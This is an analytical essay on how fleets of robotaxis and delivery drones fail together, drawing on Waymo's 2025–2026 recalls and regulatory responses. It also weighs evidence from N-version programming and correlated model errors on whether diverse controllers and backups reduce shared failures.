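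A car with no connection still has its cameras, its map and its driving software. It could ignore gaps of a few seconds and, if the gap lasts longer, finish a short trip or leave the fast road and park. But the longer it drives offline, the more it may miss, including messages from officials telling cars to leave an area.

Letting each car decide for itself also removes a human check. If Waymo's cars had crossed all 7,000 dark signals without human confirmation and misjudged one in 1,000, they would have made seven dangerous crossings. Waymo has not published the error rates needed to judge whether that is better than blocking an ambulance, but it chose to have its cars request confirmation less often during regional power cuts.

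### Stopping places, queues and early pauses

Cars that try to pull over can still block a street if they choose the same kerb. Choosing at random does not solve this, because if ten cars each pick one of 20 free places, the chance that they all pick different ones is only about 7 per cent. The operator could instead reserve a different place for each car while the connection still works, and update the list every few minutes. Each car would then have somewhere to go if the connection failed. It would also need a second choice, because a delivery van may be parked in the first.

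When requests pile up, the operator can answer the most urgent first. Suppose 200 cars are waiting, staff answer 20 a minute, and ten cars are blocking ambulances or trams. If staff answer in order of arrival, one of those ten might wait ten minutes. If staff answer those ten first, all of them get an answer within about half a minute. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that Waymo has introduced this kind of triage system. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say when the company would have more capacity.

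Staff also have to notice when a car with no urgent problem is blocking other robotaxis. But prioritizing requests does not let staff answer more of them per minute. To reduce demand, the operator has to take cars off the road, and start early because cars with passengers need to finish their trips. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged, and the city's reports peaked in the two hours after that. If trips take 20 minutes and cars then need another 20 to park, the operator should stop accepting rides at least 40 minutes before it expects to run out of remote staff.

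An operator could, for example, stop accepting rides when half of its remote staff are busy and requests for their help have doubled within ten minutes. Such a rule will sometimes suspend the service for a problem that would have passed, and people may need rides during an emergency. But an hour's pause does much less harm to the operator than a hundred blocked junctions would do to the city.

Sending every car home at once can create another queue, especially if the depots have no power. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves.

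San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency services after an earthquake, fire or flood. Such a disaster could disable roads, mobile networks and depots at the same time, so an exercise that removes only one of them would be too easy. Since July 2026, California has required operators to give emergency crews a phone line that reaches a human within 30 seconds. That would have spared the dispatcher most of the 53-minute call, but the person who answers still needs a way to move the car.

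### Drones that must land together

A drone has less time than a car, because it uses energy even when it stays in one place. When it loses its control link, it usually follows a lost-link procedure that the operator programmed before take-off:

1. It waits a few seconds for the signal to return, either hovering or continuing on its route.
2. It may climb to a set height to clear obstacles and regain the signal.
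3. It flies a planned route to its base or another landing site.
4. It lands earlier if its battery runs low.

A delivery drone that steers itself may also be allowed to complete its flight. Whatever the procedure, it should be predictable, so that air traffic controllers and the pilots of nearby aircraft know where the drone will go.

Returning to base works well for one drone. But if a control station fails, every drone that depends on it may turn back at once. Suppose a base has four landing pads, each landing occupies a pad for a minute, and each drone arrives with enough energy to hover for five minutes. If they all arrive together:

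drones that can land in time = pads × landings per pad per minute × minutes of reserve = 4 × 1 × 5 = 20

Under the proposed Part 108 permit, a delivery company could fly 100 active drones, which would need 25 minutes to land. Drones that start from different distances will arrive at different times, which shortens the queue. The operator can shorten it further by staggering departures, assigning each drone its own waiting height and reserving other landing sites. When drones have to queue, those with the least battery should land first.

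Pilots can become a bottleneck too. If one pilot supervises 20 drones and each needs a 30-second decision, the last drone waits almost ten minutes, twice as long as it can hover in this example, so the landing order has to work without the pilot.

A drone that loses satellite navigation may be unable to find its way back. It then needs another way to estimate its position, such as cameras that track the ground, or it has to land nearby. Operators should also test how a group of drones responds when the control link and satellite navigation fail together.

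Before ordering a whole fleet to land, the operator also needs to consider whether landing could trigger the fault. At Pendleton in 2024, a false altitude reading caused both of Amazon's drones to shut off their motors in mid-air as they came in to land. If a whole fleet had been flying with that fault, an order to land immediately could have brought down every drone that carried it out. The operator would have done better to keep the drones in the air for as long as their batteries allowed, move them away from people and look for a way to override the reading.

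## Restricting, repairing and returning a fleet to service

Once an operator knows that its machines share a fault, it has to decide what they may do until engineers repair the fault. It has five main choices, which it can combine.

| Choice | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ground every machine | Amazon stopped all MK30 deliveries in January 2025 | No service at all |
| Remove a capability | Waymo took its cars off freeways in May and November 2026 | Longer trips |
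| Restrict places or weather | Waymo barred its cars from fast roads at risk of flooding | Gaps in the service |
| Patch the software | Waymo changed how its cars treat school buses | Time, and a risk of new faults |
| Carry on and watch | Waymo kept driving in Austin during school hours | More failures of the same kind |

Grounding the fleet works even if nobody knows what triggers the fault, but it disrupts service the most. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so a day without service would cancel over 70,000. Grounding could also cause injuries if passengers switch to more dangerous cars. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo claims 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that is right and human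 drivers have three such crashes per million miles, replacing a fleet that drives 6 million miles a week with human drivers would cause about 15 more injury crashes a week.

If the fault affects only one kind of driving, the operator can remove that capability and keep the rest of the service. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing California's freeways could change the robotaxis' routes, the length of rides and their cost compared with Uber or Lyft. A 12-mile trip takes 12 minutes at 60 mph but almost half an hour at 25 mph, so each car completes fewer trips a day. Passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles complained about slow rides before Waymo's cars could use freeways, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Moving trips to city streets also shifts some risk from road workers to pedestrians and cyclists, although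 a robotaxi company usually has far more experience on those streets.

Sometimes an operator cannot easily keep its vehicles away from the conditions that trigger a failure. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when a police officer directing traffic gave it a hand signal. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and that it reached the last cars on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. Waymo could hardly have kept its cars away from every such intersection, because officers often start directing traffic without warning. The public record does not establish whether a trained model or conventional code made the car move off.

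### How a restriction reaches every car within hours

A robotaxi already has software that keeps it inside its operating domain. To take a fleet off freeways, an operator only has to change the data that this software uses:

1. Staff mark every freeway as closed in the map or the routing service.
2. The routing service stops planning trips on freeways.
3. Cars already on a freeway leave at the next suitable exit.
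4. Each car confirms that it has the new limits. The operator assigns no more trips to a car that doesn't.

Closing roads to the fleet doesn't require retraining the model, and engineers can check the change quickly because it only removes roads. It can still send several hundred cars down the same parallel street. If there is no immediate danger, the operator could try the change on a few cars first, even if only for ten minutes.

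Changing how a car drives takes much longer than restricting its operation. The flood restriction took less than a day, but the last cars received the school-bus correction 18 days after the company decided, on 30 October 2025, to send it out without waiting for its next regular release.

A restriction works best if the operator can tell in advance where the trigger will be, which is harder with floodwater than with freeways. Waymo's April flood restriction was too narrow to keep its fleet out of floods. Within weeks, in May 2026, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April limits applied to faster roads, so the cars may have reached the water on slower ones.

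### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway driving provides the longest public record of a fleet losing and regaining a capability. The company started driverless rides on California freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks six times. Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group that reviews such events, began meeting on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

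On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area left open lanes and drove between cones into adjacent closed lanes where people were working. The cars in Phoenix had instead missed signs on a ramp. Elliot Slade told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that a car carrying him and his fiancée that month sped through a construction zone with police chasing it. The committee met on 19 May and took the cars off freeways.

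Waymo's Safety Board, which decides on recalls, asked for more information on 1 June and chose a recall on 8 June. NHTSA's acknowledgement dates the company's report to 12 June, while the first published version carries the date 17 June. That version promised software improvements but described no finished repair. Waymo filed the details in an amended report on 2 July. The repair had several parts:

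- better recognition of freeway construction zones
- a higher priority for construction zones relative to other hazards
- lower speed if the car detects that it may be in one
- a better response to emergency vehicles in that situation
- better information about planned roadworks, and more help from remote assistance

This covered both causes that Waymo had left open, poor recognition and misplaced priority. The updates went out between 16 and 29 June. According to NHTSA's copy of the amended report, Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, before the last cars had the new software. Freedom Bunker dates the return to 29 July in Phoenix. The two dates could both be right if Waymo first sent the cars onto freeways without customers.

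The next known entries were eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, reported by Rivers. They presumably include three cars that entered roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, a date given by The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 6 November another Waymo car tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where patrol cars were holding back all the traffic behind them so that someone could clear debris from the road. Officers had to block the Waymo with their cars. Waymo tightened its freeway limits that day, but three more of its cars entered closed lanes on 9 November.

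California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. The company filed two recalls on 19 November, one for the closed lanes and one for the hand signals.

Press reports sometimes confuse these events. The three cars of 5 November are different from the three of 9 November, and a software update has completed only one of the two November recalls. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* covers both recalls but says that a software update handles "the recall". The table lists Waymo's recalls since 2025 that are mentioned in this account.

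| Number | Filed | Fault | Cars | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E034 | May 2025 | Hitting gates and chains | 1,212 | Finished in December 2024 |
| 25E084 | December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Finished on 17 November 2025 |
| 26E026 | May 2026 | Driving into floodwater on fast roads | 3,791 | Restriction first, final repair to follow |
| 26E035 | June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Finished on 29 June 2026 |
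| 26E086 | November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway trips, final repair to follow |
| 26E087 | November 2026 | Moving off against an officer's signal | 4,488 | Finished on 6 November 2026 |

It is hard to tell whether the June repair helped. Waymo recorded 13 entries into roadworks in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn. The number of recalled cars was about 16 per cent higher in autumn, so the rate per car fell by roughly 30 per cent. But several cars often entered the same roadworks, so there are few independent cases and the difference could easily be due to chance. Waymo also restricted freeway driving during part of the spring. It has not published the number of closures its cars passed in each period, which would be far more informative.

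It is also unclear why there were no publicly reported entries in the 14 weeks from 25 June to the end of September. At the autumn rate there would have been about 27. Waymo may have driven little on freeways at first, a later software version may have made the fault worse, or the company's count may start on 1 October.

Waymo's partial measures failed. It relied on better information about closures after the Phoenix incidents and on tighter limits after 6 November, but more cars entered closed lanes each time. Taking the cars off freeways altogether prevents these failures because it doesn't depend on recognising a closure.

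### Who can order a stop

The operator can act fastest because it has the data and controls the cars. Waymo's committee restricted freeway driving within a day of the May incidents, while its Safety Board took three weeks to decide on a recall. Separating the two decisions makes sense because a temporary restriction needs less evidence than a formal declaration of a defect. But the people who make both decisions work for Waymo, which loses money when its cars stop.

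California can change or withdraw a company's permit. Only one of the state's responses to Cruise's problems in 2023 took all of the company's driverless cars off the road. That response was very broad, and Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The DMV's April 2026 rules also let it impose narrower restrictions, according to Freedom Bunker, so it could take Waymo off freeways without ending its service on city streets. The freeway order covers driverless testing as well as passenger service, but Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

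The order came five days after the traffic break on Interstate 280, and the entries of 9 November happened between the two. The DMV also has no authority outside California, so if Waymo had not restricted freeway driving elsewhere, its cars could have kept driving on freeways in Phoenix with the same controller.

NHTSA has national authority, but it does not approve driving systems before companies use them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) explains that manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates possible defects afterwards. A recall usually involves these steps:

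1. The company decides that it has found a safety defect and reports it to NHTSA.
2. NHTSA acknowledges the report and publishes it.
3. The company repairs the vehicles, or restricts them while it works on a repair.
4. If the repair was not ready at first, the company describes it in an amended report.
5. If failures continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the repair was adequate.

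NHTSA can order a recall if a company refuses to issue one, but it must first investigate and give the company a chance to respond, which is too slow to stop cars the same evening. A recall also doesn't automatically take vehicles off the road. In the flood case, NHTSA acknowledged the restriction as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final remedy.

The date of a recall is a poor guide to when the danger existed. Waymo's cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed at least seven times between 2022 and 2024. All the affected cars had corrected software by late December 2024, but the recall came in May 2025. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that federal law requires a company to report a safety defect even after repairing it. In the closed-lane recall, however, Waymo reported the defect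 before it had a repair.

When a company owns every affected car, it doesn't have to write to owners or wait for them to visit a dealer, so a recall can cover a whole fleet and still cause little disruption. Waymo's flood recall covered all of its driverless cars, and Zoox's recall over a fault involving smoke covered its whole fleet.

California's emergency officials have a quicker but narrower power. They can draw a boundary on a digital map to keep driverless cars out of an area, which ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) describes as geofencing. The company must send the instruction to its cars within two minutes, but a car may need longer to get out. At 25 mph, a car could drive another 0.8 miles before the instruction arrived, so officials should draw the boundary well outside the fire or flood if they can.

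California's new rules also let police cite companies for their cars' moving violations (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). A citation creates a dated record of a failure without relying on the company to report it, though it doesn't stop the fleet.

### Whether the school-bus repair worked

The school-bus case shows how hard it can be to judge a repair. By 20 November 2025, Austin's school district had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars out of the area while children were getting on and off buses, until it had finished its software updates and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to a district spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

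Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to. She also asked whether it had a software fix and would file a recall. Her questions did not oblige Waymo to stop.

Waymo had a reasonable argument for continuing, because it had just corrected the flaw in every affected car. But the request covered only one district for a few hours on school days, and Waymo could have resumed full service once it had evidence that the correction worked. The district had counted 20 violations by 1 December, and Education Week (2026) puts the total at 23 by January.

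The correction addressed the flaw introduced by the August 2025 update. Waymo linked only 12 citations to that flaw, the last from 14 November, and other violations may have had other causes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports six violations in Atlanta since May 2025. If any happened before 20 August, the update cannot have caused them.

At least one later violation followed a mistake by remote assistance staff. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026 for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them after the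 Waymo.

In this preliminary account, the operating procedure contributed to the violation, though the controller also needed help with a bus whose signals were on. Correcting the car's planning software would not have stopped an agent from giving the wrong answer. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm before a car passes a possible school bus, which would add some seconds to a stop. If each agent wrongly answered "No" once in 100 times and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. In practice, their mistakes might not be independent, because both agents could misread the same unclear picture.

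NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026, in part to find out what caused the violations after the correction, which outnumber those before it.

Even so, the correction may have prevented many violations. Suppose Waymo cars illegally passed 25 buses in the 13 school weeks before the correction and 26 in the 35 school weeks after it. Just over half of the violations would have come after the correction, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about 60 per cent. If the fleet grew over that time, the rate per mile would have fallen even more. Regulators should compare rates, although a lower rate doesn't prove that the original flaw has gone.

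Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026. This is fairly strong evidence of an improvement. In Austin alone, three violations came to light between early December and late January, about one every two school weeks. At that pace, Austin would have had about ten more in the 20 or so school weeks from April to early November. But the comparison assumes that the buses' cameras and the police caught violations as reliably as before. It also doesn't show which of Waymo's changes made the difference, or whether the cars met fewer buses.

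### What evidence should allow a return

The DMV will lift its freeway ban when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. According to CBS News, the company must provide evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The department has not published how many successful encounters it would require, or how often a car may fail.

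Before returning a fleet to service, a company should be able to explain the failures. If engineers know that a car misread a certain arrangement of cones, they can change that part of the controller and test it with many similar arrangements. If they know only that the car either failed to recognise the coned-off zone or gave it too little priority, they cannot be sure that they have repaired the right thing, and the company would need much more evidence from the road.

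That evidence should come from encounters with closures, since most freeway miles contain none. Suppose the old software entered one in every 500 closures it met. By the rule of three, the new software would have to pass 1,500 closures without entering one to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is better at all, and 15,000 to show that it is at least ten times better. Fifty test cars that each met three different closures a night would reach 1,500 in ten nights and 15,000 in 100. The company would learn much less if all the cars drove past the same three closures.

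Safety drivers let engineers collect this evidence without endangering road workers, but they also make failures harder to count, because a good safety driver takes over before the car reaches the cones. Engineers then have to simulate what the car would have done next and include in the count any case in which it would have entered the closed lane.

After these tests, the company could return to freeways in one region with a limited number of cars. Starting with daytime trips would reduce the danger, because much road maintenance takes place at night, but weeks without an incident would then provide little evidence about night-time roadworks. Given the quiet summer of 2026, regulators should be cautious about accepting a period without failures unless they know how many closures the cars encountered.

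The company and the regulator should also agree beforehand on what would bring the restriction back. If the fault has already come back once, a single entry into a closed lane could be enough to take every car off freeways again. The company would restore the restriction within hours and investigate afterwards. Later software updates should have to pass the same closure tests, because an update can bring back a fault that an earlier one removed.

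Waymo usually answers criticism by citing its overall safety record. It now claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes. In December 2025 it claimed 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) noted that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but that the crash rate per million miles is falling.

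This record is a strong reason not to ground the whole fleet over the freeway fault, but a weak reason to keep the cars on freeways, because Waymo can stop freeway driving and still provide most of its service. The overall averages also contain little information about what happens when a car enters roadworks at speed. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents, but that is a small sample. If each entry had a 20 per cent chance of causing a collision, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance of seeing none in 11.

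## Different controllers and independent backups

Testing, staged releases and restrictions all leave the same controller on every machine. Operators and regulators can also make the machines less alike, in four main ways.

| Measure | Can it prevent a crash on one machine? | Can it reduce how many machines fail together? |
|---|---|---|
| A simple safety channel on each machine | Yes | Fewer crash, but many may stop at once |
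| Several trained models that vote on each machine | Yes | Only if the models make different mistakes |
| Different software versions across the fleet | No | Yes, for software flaws |
| Several suppliers in one city | No | Yes, for software flaws and some shared services |

Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix. A good backup in each car might have prevented both collisions, whereas a different controller in the second car could have prevented only the second collision.

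The value of all four measures depends on how often two different systems fail in the same situation.

### Why separately written programs fail together

In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the programs vote on each answer. If each program failed once in 1,000 cases, independently of the others, a given pair would fail together once in a million cases. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why engineers should not expect joint failures to be this rare, even if the teams never communicate.

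Their model gives every situation x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a program picked at random from all those such teams might write would fail in it. In any one situation two programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The average over all the situations that the programs meet is:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

Here p, the average of θ, is the probability that a single program fails, and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. Unless every situation is equally hard, this variance is positive and joint failures are more common than they would be if programs failed independently.

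Suppose 1 per cent of driving situations are hard, and each version of a controller fails in 10 per cent of those and never in the others. Each version's overall failure probability, p, is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If failures were independent, both versions would fail together with probability p², or in one situation per million. In this model, they fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or in one situation per ten thousand, which is a hundred times as often. If the first version fails, the situation must be hard, so the second has a 10 per cent chance of failing too.

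A second version still helps, because two copies of one controller that receive the same input would fail together once per thousand situations, ten times as often as two different versions.

Voting helps less, because a majority of three versions still fails in 2.8 per cent of the hard situations, or about one situation in 3,600 overall. That is between three and four times less often than a single version fails. If the versions failed independently, the improvement would be more than 300 times. If each version failed in 60 per cent of the hard situations, a majority would fail in 65 per cent of them, so voting would be worse than using one version. Eckhardt and Lee also considered a case where a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs. They needed 17 voting programs to get below one failure in a billion runs, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

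Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. For example, controller A might rely on cameras and struggle in low sun, while controller B relies on radar and struggles near metal bridges. In this example, 1 per cent of situations are hard for each controller, which fails in 10 per cent of them. If a tenth of A's hard situations are also hard for B, both fail about once per 100,000 situations. If there is no overlap, they never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent.

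Operators cannot easily know in advance that two methods will complement each other this well. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They also pointed out that the second method may produce a much less reliable program, which can cancel the benefit of using a different method. An operator would therefore have to measure how often the two systems fail together.

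### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known measurement. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran each one on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

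Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

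Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the experiment. They objected that the problem was small, the testing was inadequate and the student programmers' working methods were undisciplined. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Identical faults were rare in their own experiment with six programs.

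In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two programs can fail on the same input through different mistakes. Their critics had not published failure rates or tested for independence. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, tested for independence and also rejected it.

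Knight and Leveson have the better evidence on independence. It is fair to ask whether stricter methods would reduce the overlap, but their experiment did not compare methods, so it could not settle that. They insist that their only conclusion was the one about independence, although in their original paper they also suggested waiting for more evidence before using N-version programming where lives are at stake.

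The same data also give some support for diversity. The average program failed in 70 of 100,000 cases, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed in 4 of 100,000. But Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular group.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake of calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that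 contains them. Changing the model or the programming language did not reliably prevent this mistake.

Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting therefore protected poorly against mistakes that many programs shared, though it worked well against unusual ones.

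### Whether trained models share their mistakes

The evidence so far mostly suggests that different neural networks tend to fail on the same inputs, even though they learn from examples instead of following a programmer's reasoning. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports positively correlated errors among different models fitted to the same data, with a strong correlation between two neural networks.

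Research on language models has found the same pattern on a larger scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which includes a comparison of 349 models, finds that two models often choose the same wrong answer, particularly if they come from the same developer or are both accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more alike as models become more capable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often missed it because the models that were wrong tended to choose the same option.

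These results come from legal questions and don't provide a figure for driving, but their likely cause applies to driving too. Language models learn from much of the same text, and one company's perception models will often learn from the same recordings. If the people who labelled those recordings regularly overlooked pedestrians lying on the ground, every network trained on the labels would probably overlook them too. Models that use different sensors and different recordings are more likely to make different mistakes.

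An operator can measure how often two models miss the same objects. Suppose each model misses one pedestrian in 1,000. The operator should count how many of the first model's missed pedestrians the second also missed. If the second missed one in ten of them, it catches 90 per cent of the first model's misses, not the 99.9 per cent that its overall record suggests. The count has to cover individual people and vehicles, because a model can find 30 cars in a picture and miss a child. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes reliability measures at this level of detail for groups of object detectors.

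Voting on what the car should do is harder. If one model steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, both may be correct, but the average of the two paths leads into the obstacle. Voting systems therefore have to choose one of the proposed paths, and they need a rule for when the proposals differ too much.

Some operators may prefer the cheaper method of running the same software on slightly different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues describe a computer system in which two loosely synchronised copies of the same software tolerated 82 per cent of software failures, because the copies were rarely in exactly the same state. In another experiment, researchers reran Knight and Leveson's programs with slightly altered inputs after a failure. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on the fault. A car could analyse a camera picture twice, once with the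 brightness changed. This might help if the network had narrowly failed to detect a pedestrian, but not if it had never learned to recognise people in that position.

### A simple channel that can overrule the controller

A much simpler backup offers more protection than a second copy of a complex controller, because engineers can check it thoroughly and it has less in common with the main controller. In a car, the backup might use a laser scanner to measure the distance to anything solid ahead and brake if the gap becomes too short, without having to identify the obstacle. The mechanical landing switches on Amazon's older MK27 drone were a similar safeguard.

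The second system does not have to be complete. In a 1985 experiment described by Littlewood and colleagues, a backup program took over when a check detected a failure in the main program, masking about 70 per cent of the main program's failures. If a fleet had six dangerous errors a week, a backup that masked the same share would leave about two.

A simple backup only protects against dangers it can detect. One that brakes for solid obstacles might have helped when Waymo's cars hit gates, or the towed pickup. It would probably not have stopped them from passing school buses or driving between cones into a closed lane, because the way ahead was often clear. Most of Waymo's recalls since 2025 concern failures of the second kind. To prevent those, the backup would have to recognise buses, cones and police officers, so it would probably need trained models of its own.

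Drago and colleagues compared the voting design described earlier with three designs in which one channel drives, another checks it and a fallback can stop the car. Over 35,000 hours of operation, the safest design had separate checkers for the driving channel and the fallback. The voting design kept the car in service longest if its healthy channels seldom disagreed. If they disagreed about once every 10,000 hours, it was the least safe design and the first to stop working.

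These rankings depend on assumed failure rates. In the model's basic case, common causes account for an eighth of the failures of complex parts. Simple parts, such as voters and selectors, have no common-cause failures in the model. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved more than one program. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that an eighth may be too low for channels built to the same specification.

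Aircraft makers have reached different conclusions about whether using different software versions is worth the drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used different versions in the flight controls of each A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the software teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor in each aircraft.

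A backup has a further drawback in a fleet because it is also a shared component. If heavy snow makes the laser scanner detect a wall that isn't there, every car in the storm may brake. Even a backup that works perfectly usually prevents a crash by stopping the car. That is much better for the people inside, but a shared flaw that triggers the backup in 300 cars still leaves the city with 300 stopped cars.

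### Different versions across one fleet

An operator could permanently run two controllers, each on half of its machines, instead of mixing versions only while an update spreads. In the beta-factor example, a common cause disabled all 4,000 machines about once in 274 years. With two equally reliable controllers that had separate flaws, 2,000 machines would fail together about once in 137 years. No single machine would be safer, so the expected number of failures would stay the same, but the standard deviation would fall by about 30 per cent.

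Whether splitting the fleet between two controllers helps depends on how many stopped cars the city can handle at once. If 800 cars operate there and the emergency services can work around 500 stopped cars, two groups of 400 would keep each failure manageable. If the city can cope with only 20, the split would double the number of serious failures and make each only somewhat less severe. Limiting each group to 20 cars would take 40 controllers, which is impractical, so the operator should work on fallback manoeuvres instead.

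Using two controllers also reduces the risk that the whole fleet is more dangerous than expected. In an earlier example, a new controller had a 90 per cent chance of causing 300 crashes a year and a 10 per cent chance of causing 3,000. If the operator splits the fleet between two such controllers, and their crash rates are independent, the chance of 3,000 crashes falls to 1 per cent. The chance that exactly one controller is bad, causing 1,650 crashes across the fleet, is 18 per cent. Splitting the fleet doesn't change the average number of crashes, but it lets the operator compare the two groups on the same roads and soon move every car to the better controller.

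Once the operator knows which controller is better, continuing to use the other causes extra crashes. If one causes one crash per million miles and the other causes two, an evenly split fleet that drives 300 million miles a year will have 450 crashes, compared with 300 if every vehicle used the better controller. Preventing blocked streets would rarely justify 150 extra crashes a year.

Evidence about each version also accumulates more slowly. At Waymo's pace, the 46 weeks needed to show a lower death rate than human drivers have would become 92 weeks for each version, and engineers could not change either version much in that time. They would have to run every simulation and track test twice, and check after every incident whether the other version had the same fault. A flaw in one version would cause half as many failures while they repaired it, but they would have two sets of flaws to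 repair.

An operator could save most of this expense by using an older release as the second version. But the two would share most of their code and training data, so they would probably perform poorly in the same situations, and the older one would lack recent fixes. A separately developed controller needs its own developers and recordings, which few companies could afford. Most operators would probably prevent more harm by spending the same money on a good safety channel.

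### Several suppliers in one city

Competing companies already pay for separate controllers, so a city can get this kind of diversity without asking any operator to build two. It also gets separate servers, maps and remote staff. When California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, Waymo could keep driving in San Francisco. This protection is currently weak in the United States because Waymo dominates the market.

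Separate companies can still make the same mistake, as Cruise and Waymo did when their cars kept moving after a collision. Companies work from the same traffic laws and safety standards, hire from the same pool of engineers and may buy the same sensors. If two carmakers bought their driving software from one supplier, both brands of robotaxi in a city could be running the same controller.

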